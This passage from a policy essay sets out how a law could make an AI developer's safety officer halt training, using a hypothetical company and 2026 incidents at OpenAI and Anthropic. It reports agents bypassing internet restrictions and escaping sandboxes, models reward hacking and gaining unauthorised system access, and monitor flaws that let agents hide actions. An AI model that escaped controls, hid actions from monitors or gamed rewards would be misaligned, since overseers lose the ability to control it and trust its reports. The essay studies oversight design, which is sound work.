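The left side is the expected loss that the halt would prevent. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest probability that justifies a halt, which is C ÷ (e × L). Suppose stopping Northmoor for ten weeks costs $200 million and would prevent half the expected loss. The threshold is then 200 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 40%, for a loss of $1 billion, and 0.4% for a loss of $100 billion.

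| Size of loss | Halt prevents 10% | Halt prevents 50% | Halt prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never worthwhile | 40% | 22% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 4% | 2.2% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 0.4% | 0.22% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer, but the range of losses is plausible. xAI's framework sets its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that states how likely a harm of a given size can be before the company considers it unacceptable.

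The columns reflect the earlier argument about rivals. A halt may prevent most of the loss from stolen weights, but it may prevent only a tenth of the loss from misuse if a competitor will release an equally capable model next month. In that case the officer needs far stronger evidence to justify a halt.

The rule has serious gaps. It puts deaths and dollars on one scale, and it treats losses from which society can recover like those from which it cannot. It does not account for who bears the losses: the company bears much of the cost of a halt, while the public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe. It also leaves out the value of what could be learned during a halt and the possibility of a partial halt at a fraction of the cost. Above all, nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.4% from one of 4% or 0.04%, and for very large losses the rule's result depends on that difference.

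The officer should not excuse a failure by weighing costs if the law already names that failure as a ground for halting work. If she had to weigh costs each time, the chief executive could always produce a higher cost estimate. Lawmakers should weigh the costs once, when they write the list of grounds.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable mitigation compares a model's benefits with its risks, whereas the rule compares the benefits of a halt with its cost. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the benefits outweigh it and the model would pass the bill's test. But if a ten-week halt costing $200 million would cut the expected loss in half, it would save an expected $1 billion and so be worth its cost.

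### "Cannot rule out"

These triggers had a real test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI then paused some internal work, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at that level.

If the duty to stop applied only after measurements showed that the model had crossed a threshold, it would not have begun until September. OpenAI would have had no duty to stop during those 25 days, even though the model's abilities may have been the same throughout.

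Under an opinion trigger, the answer would depend on how likely the officer thought it was that Astra had crossed the line. A company can truthfully say that it cannot rule something out whether it puts the chance at 5% or 60%, so if the law used the word "likely", the officer could have read the statement either way. OpenAI's own framework covers slightly more than measured crossings. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that the company forecasts will reach it, but it does not mention models the company is unsure about.

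OpenAI would have failed to meet an obligation only if Astra reached the Critical level and the company lacked the safeguards required at that level. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework described security measures in detail for models at the "High" level, one step below, but not for those at the Critical level. An officer could have been certain about Astra's abilities and still had no written standard for judging whether the safeguards were adequate, and an outsider would have found that even harder to judge.

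The decision rule would probably have favoured a halt. Suppose the officer had estimated a 30% chance that Astra was at the Critical level, and a 2% chance that a model at that level would cause a $100 billion loss before its safeguards were ready. The combined probability is 0.6%, above the 0.4% threshold. If she had instead estimated a 10% chance that Astra was at that level, the combined probability would be 0.2% and the rule would favour continuing. These figures are invented, and an officer at OpenAI would also have had to guess at least some of hers.

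The episode suggests a better trigger for the officer's duty when a law has already named a capability as dangerous. The duty could arise when the company can no longer show that its model is below the dangerous level, rather than when someone shows that the model is above it. OpenAI's statement would then have been enough to trigger the duty, and from 7 August the company would have had to stop any work for which it could not show adequate safeguards.

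### The reward for not testing

A duty that depends on what a company knows gives the company a reason not to look for problems, as the case of the damaged reactor at Davis-Besse showed. An AI developer can avoid finding problems even more easily than a reactor operator, because nobody can tell what a model can do without testing it.

Suppose testing the new model costs t, and Northmoor thinks the result has probability q of forcing a halt that costs C. Testing then has an expected cost of t + qC, and not testing costs nothing. A company that thought only about this duty would never test. Real companies have other reasons to test, such as avoiding lawsuits or reassuring customers, but the duty would give them a reason not to.

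The best reply is to make missing evidence trigger a halt too. If Northmoor must halt when it lacks a recent test result, then not testing costs C, the cost of a halt. Testing is cheaper whenever its cost, t, is less than (1 − q) × C, where q is the chance of a bad result. With a 20% chance of a bad result and a halt costing $200 million, Northmoor does better to test as long as the test costs less than $160 million. If the company is almost sure it would fail, it has little reason to pay for the test, but it must halt anyway.

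Lawmakers have already written rules that bar frontier AI work when required paperwork is missing or out of date. Under New York's law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar ban, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. A halt law could likewise require a current test result.

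Some developers have written testing timetables that a law could copy. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set intervals in both time and computing power. But seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on specifying how often they test. This may be because the field is young rather than because companies don't want to know what tests would find, but the scores don't show which.

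A company could avoid a missing-evidence trigger by running an easy test, so the law would have to require outside evaluators and set standards for their work. The EU's Code is a useful starting point for those standards. Kodama and Chen report that evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including a version with few safeguards if one exists, and recommend giving them at least 20 business days before release. That is four weeks, twice as long as Northmoor has, so developers would have to begin testing well before a model approached the dangerous level. A developer that began on time should be able to continue its work while the evaluators finish, if the model stays within a safety margin.

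The duty to produce evidence could also become impossible to satisfy. No test can prove that a model will never do anything dangerous, so an officer who had to halt work whenever she could not rule out all harm would have to halt it on every frontier model. The trigger should therefore apply only to named capabilities for which evaluators have an accepted test, such as breaking into a protected network. Under this rule, Northmoor would have to halt if it skipped its hacking tests. Until someone devised a reliable test for whether a model deceives its testers, the head of safety would have to rely on her discretionary power in such cases.

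## What the halt stops, what continues and how it ends

Once Northmoor's head of safety publishes her notice, everyone at the company needs to know what they may no longer do. A ban on "AI work" would be too vague, because a frontier developer does many kinds of it at once. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had a large training run under way on 1 September 2026, was holding back some smaller runs and was preparing to release a model. A halt law has to specify which of these activities must stop.

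### Five things a halt could stop

A law could forbid the company from signing new contracts, as the council rule does. It could also stop a training run, a new release, a model already in use, or the company's internal use of a model.

| What stops | Danger it removes | Danger it leaves | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spending commitments | Growth that needs new computers, staff or suppliers | Everything the company can do under existing contracts | Suppliers and recruits who had hoped for a contract |
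| A training run | New dangerous skills in that model | Theft or misuse of versions already saved | The developer and its investors |
| A new release | Misuse by people who do not yet have the model | Theft, and accidents inside the company | The developer, and customers who were waiting |
| A model already in use | Further misuse through the developer's own service | Copies that outsiders already hold | Customers, immediately |
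| Internal use | Accidents involving the developer's own agents | Theft, and misuse by customers | The developer's researchers, whose work slows down |

Northmoor has to stop its training run. A ban on release would be cheaper and easier for outsiders to check, but it would let the engineers keep training until the badly guarded weights became dangerous. It also would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. OpenAI now says its safeguards must contain a model's unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release.

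The law could therefore link each safety obligation to the activities that endanger the public if the company fails to meet it. If the model's weights were insecure, the halt would cover training. If safeguards against criminals were weak, it would cover release. If agents had escaped their test environment, it would cover internal use and any training in which the model can use tools. The officer could add other activities in her notice if she gave reasons.

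A halt can also cover part of a model. OpenAI planned to release Astra but at first limit its most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers. It also runs a monitor that can stop a single task when the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. Even a narrow halt can affect customers. OpenAI warns that such checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

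### A literal copy of the council rule

Suppose Northmoor trains its model on computers it rents for $5 million a day under a contract signed last year, and lawmakers have copied the council rule word for word. The head of safety publishes her notice on day 0, and Northmoor may not sign any new agreement that might involve spending until its board has met to consider the notice. The board takes the full 21 days.

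The training run continues throughout, because the rule does not affect existing contracts. Northmoor spends $5 million a day for 21 days, or $105 million, on training the model. On day 14 the model reaches the dangerous level of hacking skill, and the engineers spend another week improving it while the contractor's account can still copy the weights. Meanwhile, the rule delays the repairs, because the company cannot hire a security firm until the head of safety gives written permission.

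Its effect would also depend on how Northmoor got its computers. If the company rented them week by week, it would have to stop at the next renewal, but if it owned its data centre, it might need hardly any new agreements. A developer worried about a future notice could protect itself by signing longer contracts.

The rule controls a council's contracts because a council gets into trouble by spending money it does not have. Northmoor's danger comes from computing, so the ban has to apply to the computing. A redrafted rule might read:

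1. From the moment the officer publishes the notice, the developer must not train an affected model any further, on its own computers or anyone else's.
2. The developer must not copy the model's weights, except to save the run or to move the weights somewhere safer.
3. The developer must not release the model or use it internally, unless the notice allows it.
4. An affected model is the model the officer names, any model made from its weights, and any other model that would reach the same dangerous level before the company finishes the repairs.
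5. The officer may permit work that reduces the danger. She must do so in writing and give her reasons.

The wide definition of an affected model prevents Northmoor from copying the half-trained weights and continuing under another name. Engineers would need perhaps a few hours to save the run before they shut it down.

Under the redraft, the run stops on day 0, two weeks of training before the model would become dangerous. Northmoor owes the same $105 million over the next 21 days, but the computers it pays for are now idle. Over the ten weeks of repairs, it owes $350 million. The company could recover some of that by using the computers for work the notice allows. If that work were worth $150 million, the net cost would be $200 million, the figure used earlier to calculate when a halt is worthwhile.

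If the law also suspended Northmoor's payments, it would only shift the loss to the data centre's owner, who would probably charge every developer more afterwards.

### What AI companies stopped in 2026

The redraft assumes that a company can stop one run, or one way of using a model, without closing down. OpenAI and Anthropic did this several times in 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a halt that began with internal use. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code. Staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume.

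The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Smaller-scale training continued after the two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

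The next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

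Anthropic paused a narrower set of activities after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its internal tests. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks in which a model practises. Most were running again by the end of August, but some still awaited a manual review or an updated monitor.

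In April, Anthropic had imposed an even smaller freeze. For about a month, nobody could change its production training environments. The company had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

These pauses are good evidence that a legal halt could name particular runs, tools or training tasks, but weaker evidence that companies would accept an expensive one. Both companies chose what to stop and reported on it themselves. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that neither had stopped altogether. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15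 million, but that is a poor guide to the cost of the pause. None of these pauses took away a product that customers were already using.

In the September incident, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether they should have stopped it. Business Standard reports that someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had written that after a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied here, they were about two hours late. A halt law should require developers to practise stopping a run, because the run will continue after an officer's notice until someone shuts the computers down.

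### What must continue

A company that stopped all its work would leave its weights unguarded. The law should exempt four kinds of work:

- Security of the weights. Northmoor must go on controlling access, checking its logs and closing accounts for as long as the weights exist.
- Monitoring. The company must keep watching any model that is still running, and its networks, in case someone has already got in.
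- Safety repairs. These include the ten weeks of work on Northmoor's access controls and the tests that show whether it has succeeded.
- Services whose sudden loss would cause harm. If a hospital relies on a model, the developer may need to keep it running until the hospital can switch to something else.

The exemption for monitoring matters because developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. In OpenAI's new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. A halt to all internal use of AI would switch off these monitors along with the models they monitor. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, so the exemption cannot be limited to a few small programs.

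Safety repairs are harder to define, because some of the work closely resembles the danger a halt is meant to prevent. During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI needed to find these flaws before it restarted training. But a halt law with no exemption for safety repairs would have forbidden the test, and a carelessly written exemption would have allowed capable agents onto the internet during a halt.

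Northmoor's head of safety could reasonably base the conditions of any permission she gives on Anthropic's guidance to its outside testers. Under that guidance, the tester should have the model try to escape before an evaluation begins, without internet access and ideally inside a second closed environment. People should supervise closely and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out.

A company could also describe ordinary development as safety work, and even useful safety research can produce a more dangerous model. To study why models misbehave, Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The officer should therefore decide whether to approve each experiment based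 on what it would create and who could access it, whatever its purpose.

Exemptions need an order of priority, because engineers can move only so many jobs to a more secure system at a time. In August, many of OpenAI's training and testing jobs on Astra were still paused because they did not yet meet the company's new security standard. OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment jobs first. A halt law could require the same order, so that a company could not restart its most profitable work before its safety and alignment work.

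The exemption for services that customers depend on should expire. Northmoor might keep an older model running for 30 days while customers find a replacement, and the officer could extend that for a hospital but not for a shopping assistant. A permanent exemption would reward a developer for making as many customers as possible dependent on a model before anyone could halt it. If the model was causing serious harm, the service would have to end sooner, and the law would need to specify who weighs that harm against the harm to customers of losing the service.

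### Who decides when work restarts

A council's freeze ends soon after councillors meet, whatever they decide, and no AI law that Perez surveyed specifies who may authorise a restart. In 2026 the companies decided this for themselves. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's safety advisers "may" review these decisions, with a board committee overseeing them. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether anyone outside the team must examine a particular restart.

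There are good reasons not to rely on the company's own judgement. OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting its largest run on 28 August. It was also adding controls meant to keep a single failure from giving risky jobs internet access. Twenty-three days later, the agent in the training run got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety argument had assumed this could not happen. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

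Northmoor's chief executive should not decide either, since the head of safety's notice would then last only as long as he tolerated it. If the head of safety decided alone, everyone at the company would know that her signature could end losses of $5 million a day. It would be better to require both her signature and that of the independent evaluator who found the contractor's account. If they disagreed, or if the company thought they were both asking for too much, a regulator could settle the dispute.

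The evaluator would need to work quickly, because each week of review would cost Northmoor $35 million. The law could require a decision within, say, seven days of the company submitting its evidence. If the evaluator missed that deadline, the case should go to the regulator, because an automatic restart would give the company a reason to submit more documents than the evaluator could read in time.

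Northmoor would first have to show that it had fixed the fault that led to the notice. The evaluator would then repeat the test that exposed the weights and look for other ways to copy them. OpenAI set itself two similar conditions in September, when it said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and carried out further attacks on its own systems.

The evidence for ending a halt should suit the activity that will resume. After pausing internal use of a model, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place, before staff used it again. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what it missed to be of low severity. A replay is a sensible minimum, but it cannot test the monitoring against misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

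In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its eventual aim is a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. A law that demanded a complete safety case today might therefore keep every halted run halted, so it is more realistic to require evidence about the named fault.

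Someone independent would still need to check that evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by 22 October. If those flaws had led to the halt, the two-signature rule would require verification before a restart.

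### A fixed end date or proof

A halt with a fixed end date is easier to plan for. Lenders can calculate its cost, and an officer who knows the company will survive 21 days without training may be more willing to publish her notice. The date also protects the company from an officer who never finds the evidence good enough to end the halt. However, the 21-day limit isn't based on how long the repairs take.

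Northmoor's model needs 14 more days of training to reach the dangerous level, and the repairs will take 70 days. If the halt lasts H days, the model reaches that level on day H + 14. Somebody could then steal a dangerous model during the 56 − H days before the repairs are finished, or not at all if the halt lasts 56 days or more.

| Length of halt | Model reaches the dangerous level | Days exposed before repairs finish | Payments for idle computers |
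|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 14 | 56 | None |
| 21 days | Day 35 | 35 | $105 million |
| 56 days | Day 70 | None | $280 million |
| 70 days | Day 84 | None | $350 million |

A 21-day halt removes three of the eight weeks of exposure. A 56-day halt removes all eight and costs $70 million less than waiting for the repairs to finish, because the engineers can train the model up to the edge of the dangerous level during the last two weeks of repairs. But the 56-day halt works only if both forecasts are right. If the repairs took 84 days, a halt that ended on day 56 would leave the weights of a dangerous model exposed for two weeks. A halt that lasted until Northmoor proved the repairs complete would end on day 84, and those weights would never be exposed.

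Ending the halt on proof of repair also gives the company a reason to work faster. Finishing the repairs a week early saves Northmoor $35 million under this rule, but nothing under a fixed date. The same incentive could tempt the company to hide a remaining fault, so the evaluator needs direct access to the systems.

A halt that ends when the conditions for resuming are shown to be met can be short. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end date and lasted 11 days. But OpenAI set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. An outsider might well have taken longer to decide, so halts under the rule could last longer.

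Lawmakers could keep some of the predictability of a fixed date by requiring a review every 21 days. At each review, the company would report its progress and the officer would say what was still missing. The halt would continue unless she and the evaluator agreed to end it. A council finance officer, by contrast, must issue a fresh notice every 21 days if a shortfall remains. Under that rule, Northmoor's officer would have to issue four notices to cover ten weeks, and the chief executive could end the halt by intimidating her out of issuing just one.

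The officer and evaluator should also be able to lift the halt in stages. OpenAI resumed work job by job, and Anthropic did so environment by environment. Anthropic also gradually restored access to the two models it had withdrawn in June. A job's size is a poor guide to when it should restart, since OpenAI restarted its largest run while still holding back some small experiments. Northmoor might first train a weaker model that nobody expected to reach the dangerous level before the repairs were complete.

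### If the company still cannot comply

Some faults will remain unfixed after every review. Northmoor's engineers might find after ten weeks that they must rebuild the whole computing system, or the company might run out of money before they finish. The law should not let the halt lapse in either case, but it could give the company other ways to end the halt.

One option is to go back to an earlier version of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. It changed the training environments and resumed from a version saved before the problem appeared. Losing three days would cost Northmoor $15 million in computing. If its model had already passed the dangerous level, Northmoor could delete the later versions and keep one that was safe to hold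 under its existing security. Deleting them would not help if someone had already copied one.

The company could also abandon the run. OpenAI said it would never resume training the model whose agent got around the internet restrictions in September, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised that behaviour. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Abandoning a model is expensive but survivable for a company with several in progress, and riskier for a smaller developer that might have only one.

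If Northmoor believes the safety obligation is unreasonable, it should be able to ask the regulator for permission to resume with different protection, such as moving the weights to another company's more secure data centre. To approve the request, the regulator would have to explain why the substitute was at least as safe. If the regulator refused and Northmoor could neither repair its systems nor use a weaker model, the halt would continue, and the company would have to either sell the project to a developer that could meet the obligation or delete the weights.

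## What the public notice would say and who would read it

Every rule about what stops and when it restarts depends on a document that Northmoor's head of safety must write. Engineers will read it to learn what they must switch off. Customers, investors, rivals and thieves will read it too, so she has to be careful about how much she includes.

### What publication adds

The law changes when the notice is published. If it appears at 9 a.m. on 3 June, an engineer can lawfully train the model until then but breaks the law by still training it that evening. With a private memo, people could dispute who had received it and when. A council's freeze begins when the finance officer's copies go out to councillors and the auditor, but a developer may have thousands of staff and several data-centre suppliers who all need to know.

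A public notice also makes the halt hard to hide or ignore. If a manager tells engineers in another city to restart the run, they can look up the notice and refuse. A hospital that planned to adopt the new model can choose another one, and investors can ask how long Northmoor's cash will last. When the company wants to resume, outsiders can compare its evidence with the failure the officer named.

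### A model notice

Northmoor's notice could be as short as this:

- Obligation. Northmoor's safety framework promises that no unauthorised person can copy the weights of a model that reaches Level 3 in tests of hacking skill.
- Shortfall. On 1 June an independent evaluator found that a contractor's account can copy the weights of Model N. The model would reach Level 3 on about 17 June. Repairs will take until about 12 August.
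- Activities stopped. From 9 a.m. on 3 June, Northmoor must not train, release or use Model N or any model made from its weights. It must not copy the weights except to save them or move them somewhere safer.
- Exemptions. Security, monitoring, the repairs and tests of the repairs continue. Products already on sale are unaffected.
- Review date. 24 June. Training may resume only when the evaluator has repeated the test and both the evaluator and the responsible officer have signed.
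- Signatory. J. Hale, head of safety and responsible officer.

The condition for resuming has a precedent in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. If the Secretary of Commerce ordered a developer to stop, the order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The notice would leave out the officer's views on how dangerous AI is in general, because nobody needs them in order to comply.

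### What developers report in confidence

Lawmakers have mostly chosen confidential reports for urgent safety problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model escaping the developer's control. The 72 hours would start once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe the incident had happened. Congress and the President would receive an annual summary without the companies' names.

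California's SB 53 is similar but normally gives developers longer to report, at 15 days. The limit drops to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reports normally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027, the Office will send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals.

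Both texts require developers to publish other documents, such as a report on each new model, but let them black out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require them to send the government a complete copy, which SB 53 does not require.

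Northmoor might not have to report its problem under either text. Nobody has yet used the contractor's account to copy the weights, so there is arguably no incident. Even a government halt could initially go unpublished, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and would require publication only of final orders. Committees of Congress would, however, receive a copy of any order within three days.

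A halt works only if engineers and suppliers obey it, and if it were secret, a handful of officials would be the only outsiders who could object if Northmoor resumed early. Confidentiality is more useful for incident reports, which help officials learn from events that have already happened. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses because pilots who report them promptly are largely safe from punishment, and AI developers might similarly admit more if the public never saw their reports.

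### Keeping the details from attackers

The model notice is obviously flawed, because a thief who read it would learn that he should bribe a contractor by about 12 August. The halt would keep the model below the dangerous level, but a thief with enough computers could steal the half-trained weights and finish the training himself.

The officer could therefore write the notice in two parts. The public description of the shortfall would become: "Northmoor's protection of the weights failed an independent test on 1 June. The company's schedule shows that repairs will finish after the promise begins to apply." The restricted part would go to the regulator, the evaluator, the board committee and the engineers making the repairs. It would identify the account and the affected systems, explain how the evaluator tested them, and give both forecast dates.

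This version only partly passes the test. A thief still learns that Northmoor's security has a weakness, and no honest wording can hide that while naming the obligation. He does not learn where the weakness is, and he cannot work out from the review date how long it will last, because every halt would be reviewed after 21 days. A thief who already knew about the account could have used it whether or not the officer published anything.

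A harder case would be an intruder who is inside Northmoor's network and does not know they have been detected. The officer could then start the halt by serving the restricted part of the notice and publish the public part up to three days later. This delay should be rare, because suddenly stopping a huge training run might alert the intruder anyway.

The restricted parts create a risk, because a regulator that holds a list of every developer's weaknesses is an attractive target for attackers. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to confidential incident reports to officials with a specific need to see them. A halt law would need at least that rule, and the regulator would need good security.

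Companies may also black out too much. The law should forbid them to remove the company's name, the activities stopped, the starting time, the review date or the signatory. The regulator could settle disputes over other details, as under the FRONTIER Act. That act would give officials 30 days to decide whether a developer had removed too much from an evaluator's report. Northmoor's first review would be over by then, so a halt law would need a decision within a few days.

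### Customers, rivals and the temptation to wait

No AI developer has had to publish such a notice, so there is no direct evidence of how customers or investors would react. Northmoor's customers could demand a right to terminate their contracts after a notice, as some councils' commercial partners have done. Lawmakers could make such clauses unenforceable, much as American bankruptcy law overrides many clauses that end a contract because one party goes bankrupt, but customers could still leave when their contracts ended.

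Suppose departing customers cost Northmoor $100 million on top of the $200 million net cost of a ten-week halt. If the halt would prevent half of a possible $10 billion loss, that loss would have to be at least 6% likely to justify the halt, up from 4% without the departures. The $300 million total overstates the cost to society, because rivals gain most of the sales Northmoor loses, but the chief executive will still cite the full amount to the head of safety.

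Rivals would also learn that Northmoor had stopped, and they might bring forward a release or try to recruit its idle researchers. They would learn little about how Northmoor builds its models. xAI objected on trade-secret grounds to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge rejected the objection at that stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. Northmoor's objection to the public part of the notice would be even weaker, because that part contains nothing about its data or methods. It might still want to use a code number in place of an unreleased model's name.

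The most serious drawback of a public notice is that it encourages delay. The worse the publicity, the more an officer gains by waiting another week in case the problem goes away, as Croydon did with its draft report. A deadline for deciding in writing would help, and so would making notices ordinary. America's nuclear regulator publishes reports of plant events in a standard form, including the leak at Oconee that operators isolated in under two hours, and few readers conclude that the operator is about to collapse. Councils rarely issue shortfall reports, which is partly why newspapers call them bankruptcy. If developers published notices of several narrow, short halts a year, each notice would probably do less damage.

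### If the developer's shares are listed

A developer listed on a stock exchange would also have to follow securities law. In the United States, a listed company must report certain kinds of events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually within four business days, but it has no general duty to announce important news at once. Under rules the Commission adopted in 2023, the events to report include material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. A weakness that nobody has exploited is probably not an incident, and a halt to training is not itself a listed event.

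If Northmoor were listed, it could therefore probably stay silent until its next regular report, as long as its earlier statements were not misleading and nobody who knew about the problem traded its shares. European rules are stricter and generally require a listed company to publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, although it may delay under certain conditions.

A public notice would end this silence, so its timing matters. If the head of safety lodged it on Tuesday afternoon for publication at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, everyone who knew about it overnight would have to avoid trading. Investors would all see it half an hour before the New York exchanges opened. Northmoor should file its own announcement at the same time, and the two documents would have to agree. If Northmoor told investors that the run had stopped for "scheduled maintenance", it could face a fraud case.

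Securities law could not replace the notice, because it bases disclosure on what matters to investors. A halt with a net cost of $200 million could threaten Northmoor's survival but would barely affect the results of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. The largest developers could therefore keep quiet about halts that matter a great deal to the public. The 2023 rules offer one useful precedent for the restricted part, since they allow the Attorney General to delay a company's disclosure of an incident if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

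### Whether American law can compel the notice

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as to silence them. Northmoor could argue that a halt law forces it to publish a damaging statement about itself.

The result would depend largely on which test a court applied. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say, and laws rarely survive it. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising and some information about products, and requires the government to show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and demands no more speech than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and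 uncontroversial.

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used this distinction between facts and judgements in a challenge to two California climate laws. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The court found that the state probably could not require companies to report emissions from their suppliers and customers, because those figures describe other people's conduct.

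The second climate law required companies to report how climate change might affect their finances. The court found that it was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation and lawsuits, and judge how climate change should influence their strategy. The court considered these subjective judgements on a politically contested issue.

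Two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, both from 2024, are less favourable to a halt law. The court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked one that required online businesses to report on risks to children, because that law made them "opine on and mitigate the risk" of harmful content, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount.

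The sentences in Northmoor's notice would probably fare differently under these rulings.

| Statement | Closest example | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| "Training stopped at 9 a.m." | A company's own emissions | Good |
| "Our protection of the weights failed a test" | A company's own emissions | Good |
| "We cannot meet this obligation in time" | Between emissions figures and climate forecasts | Uncertain |
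| "This model is an unacceptable danger to the public" | Reports on risks to children | Poor |

An officer-triggered halt depends on the third statement. Defenders of that statement would point out that it concerns Northmoor's own promise, computers and repair schedule. Northmoor would not be taking a side in a political dispute by making it, and customers and investors would want the information. The appeals court also rejected the argument that California should have limited emissions reporting to companies with publicly traded shares. That rejection would help the state if a privately owned developer objected.

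Opponents would reply that "cannot" is a prediction, and that the chief executive honestly disagrees with it. They could add that Model N is not for sale, so the notice has a weaker link to any transaction than a product label does. Scientific disagreement can also count against a compelled warning. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

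Opponents could also ask why the company must publish anything when the government could order the halt and announce it. The state could reasonably answer that engineers and suppliers have to know about a halt to obey it, but it would need evidence. The court upheld the emissions rules partly because studies had found that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, and nobody can produce such a study for a duty that no AI developer has ever had.

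Careful wording would improve the law's chances. The officer could publish the test result and the two dates in the company's own schedule, and the statute could state that work must stop. This would also protect an officer who disagreed with that conclusion. If the law instead relied on what a reasonable officer would conclude, she might have to sign an opinion she did not hold. The company could publish a reply beside her notice so that nobody mistook her statement for the chief executive's.

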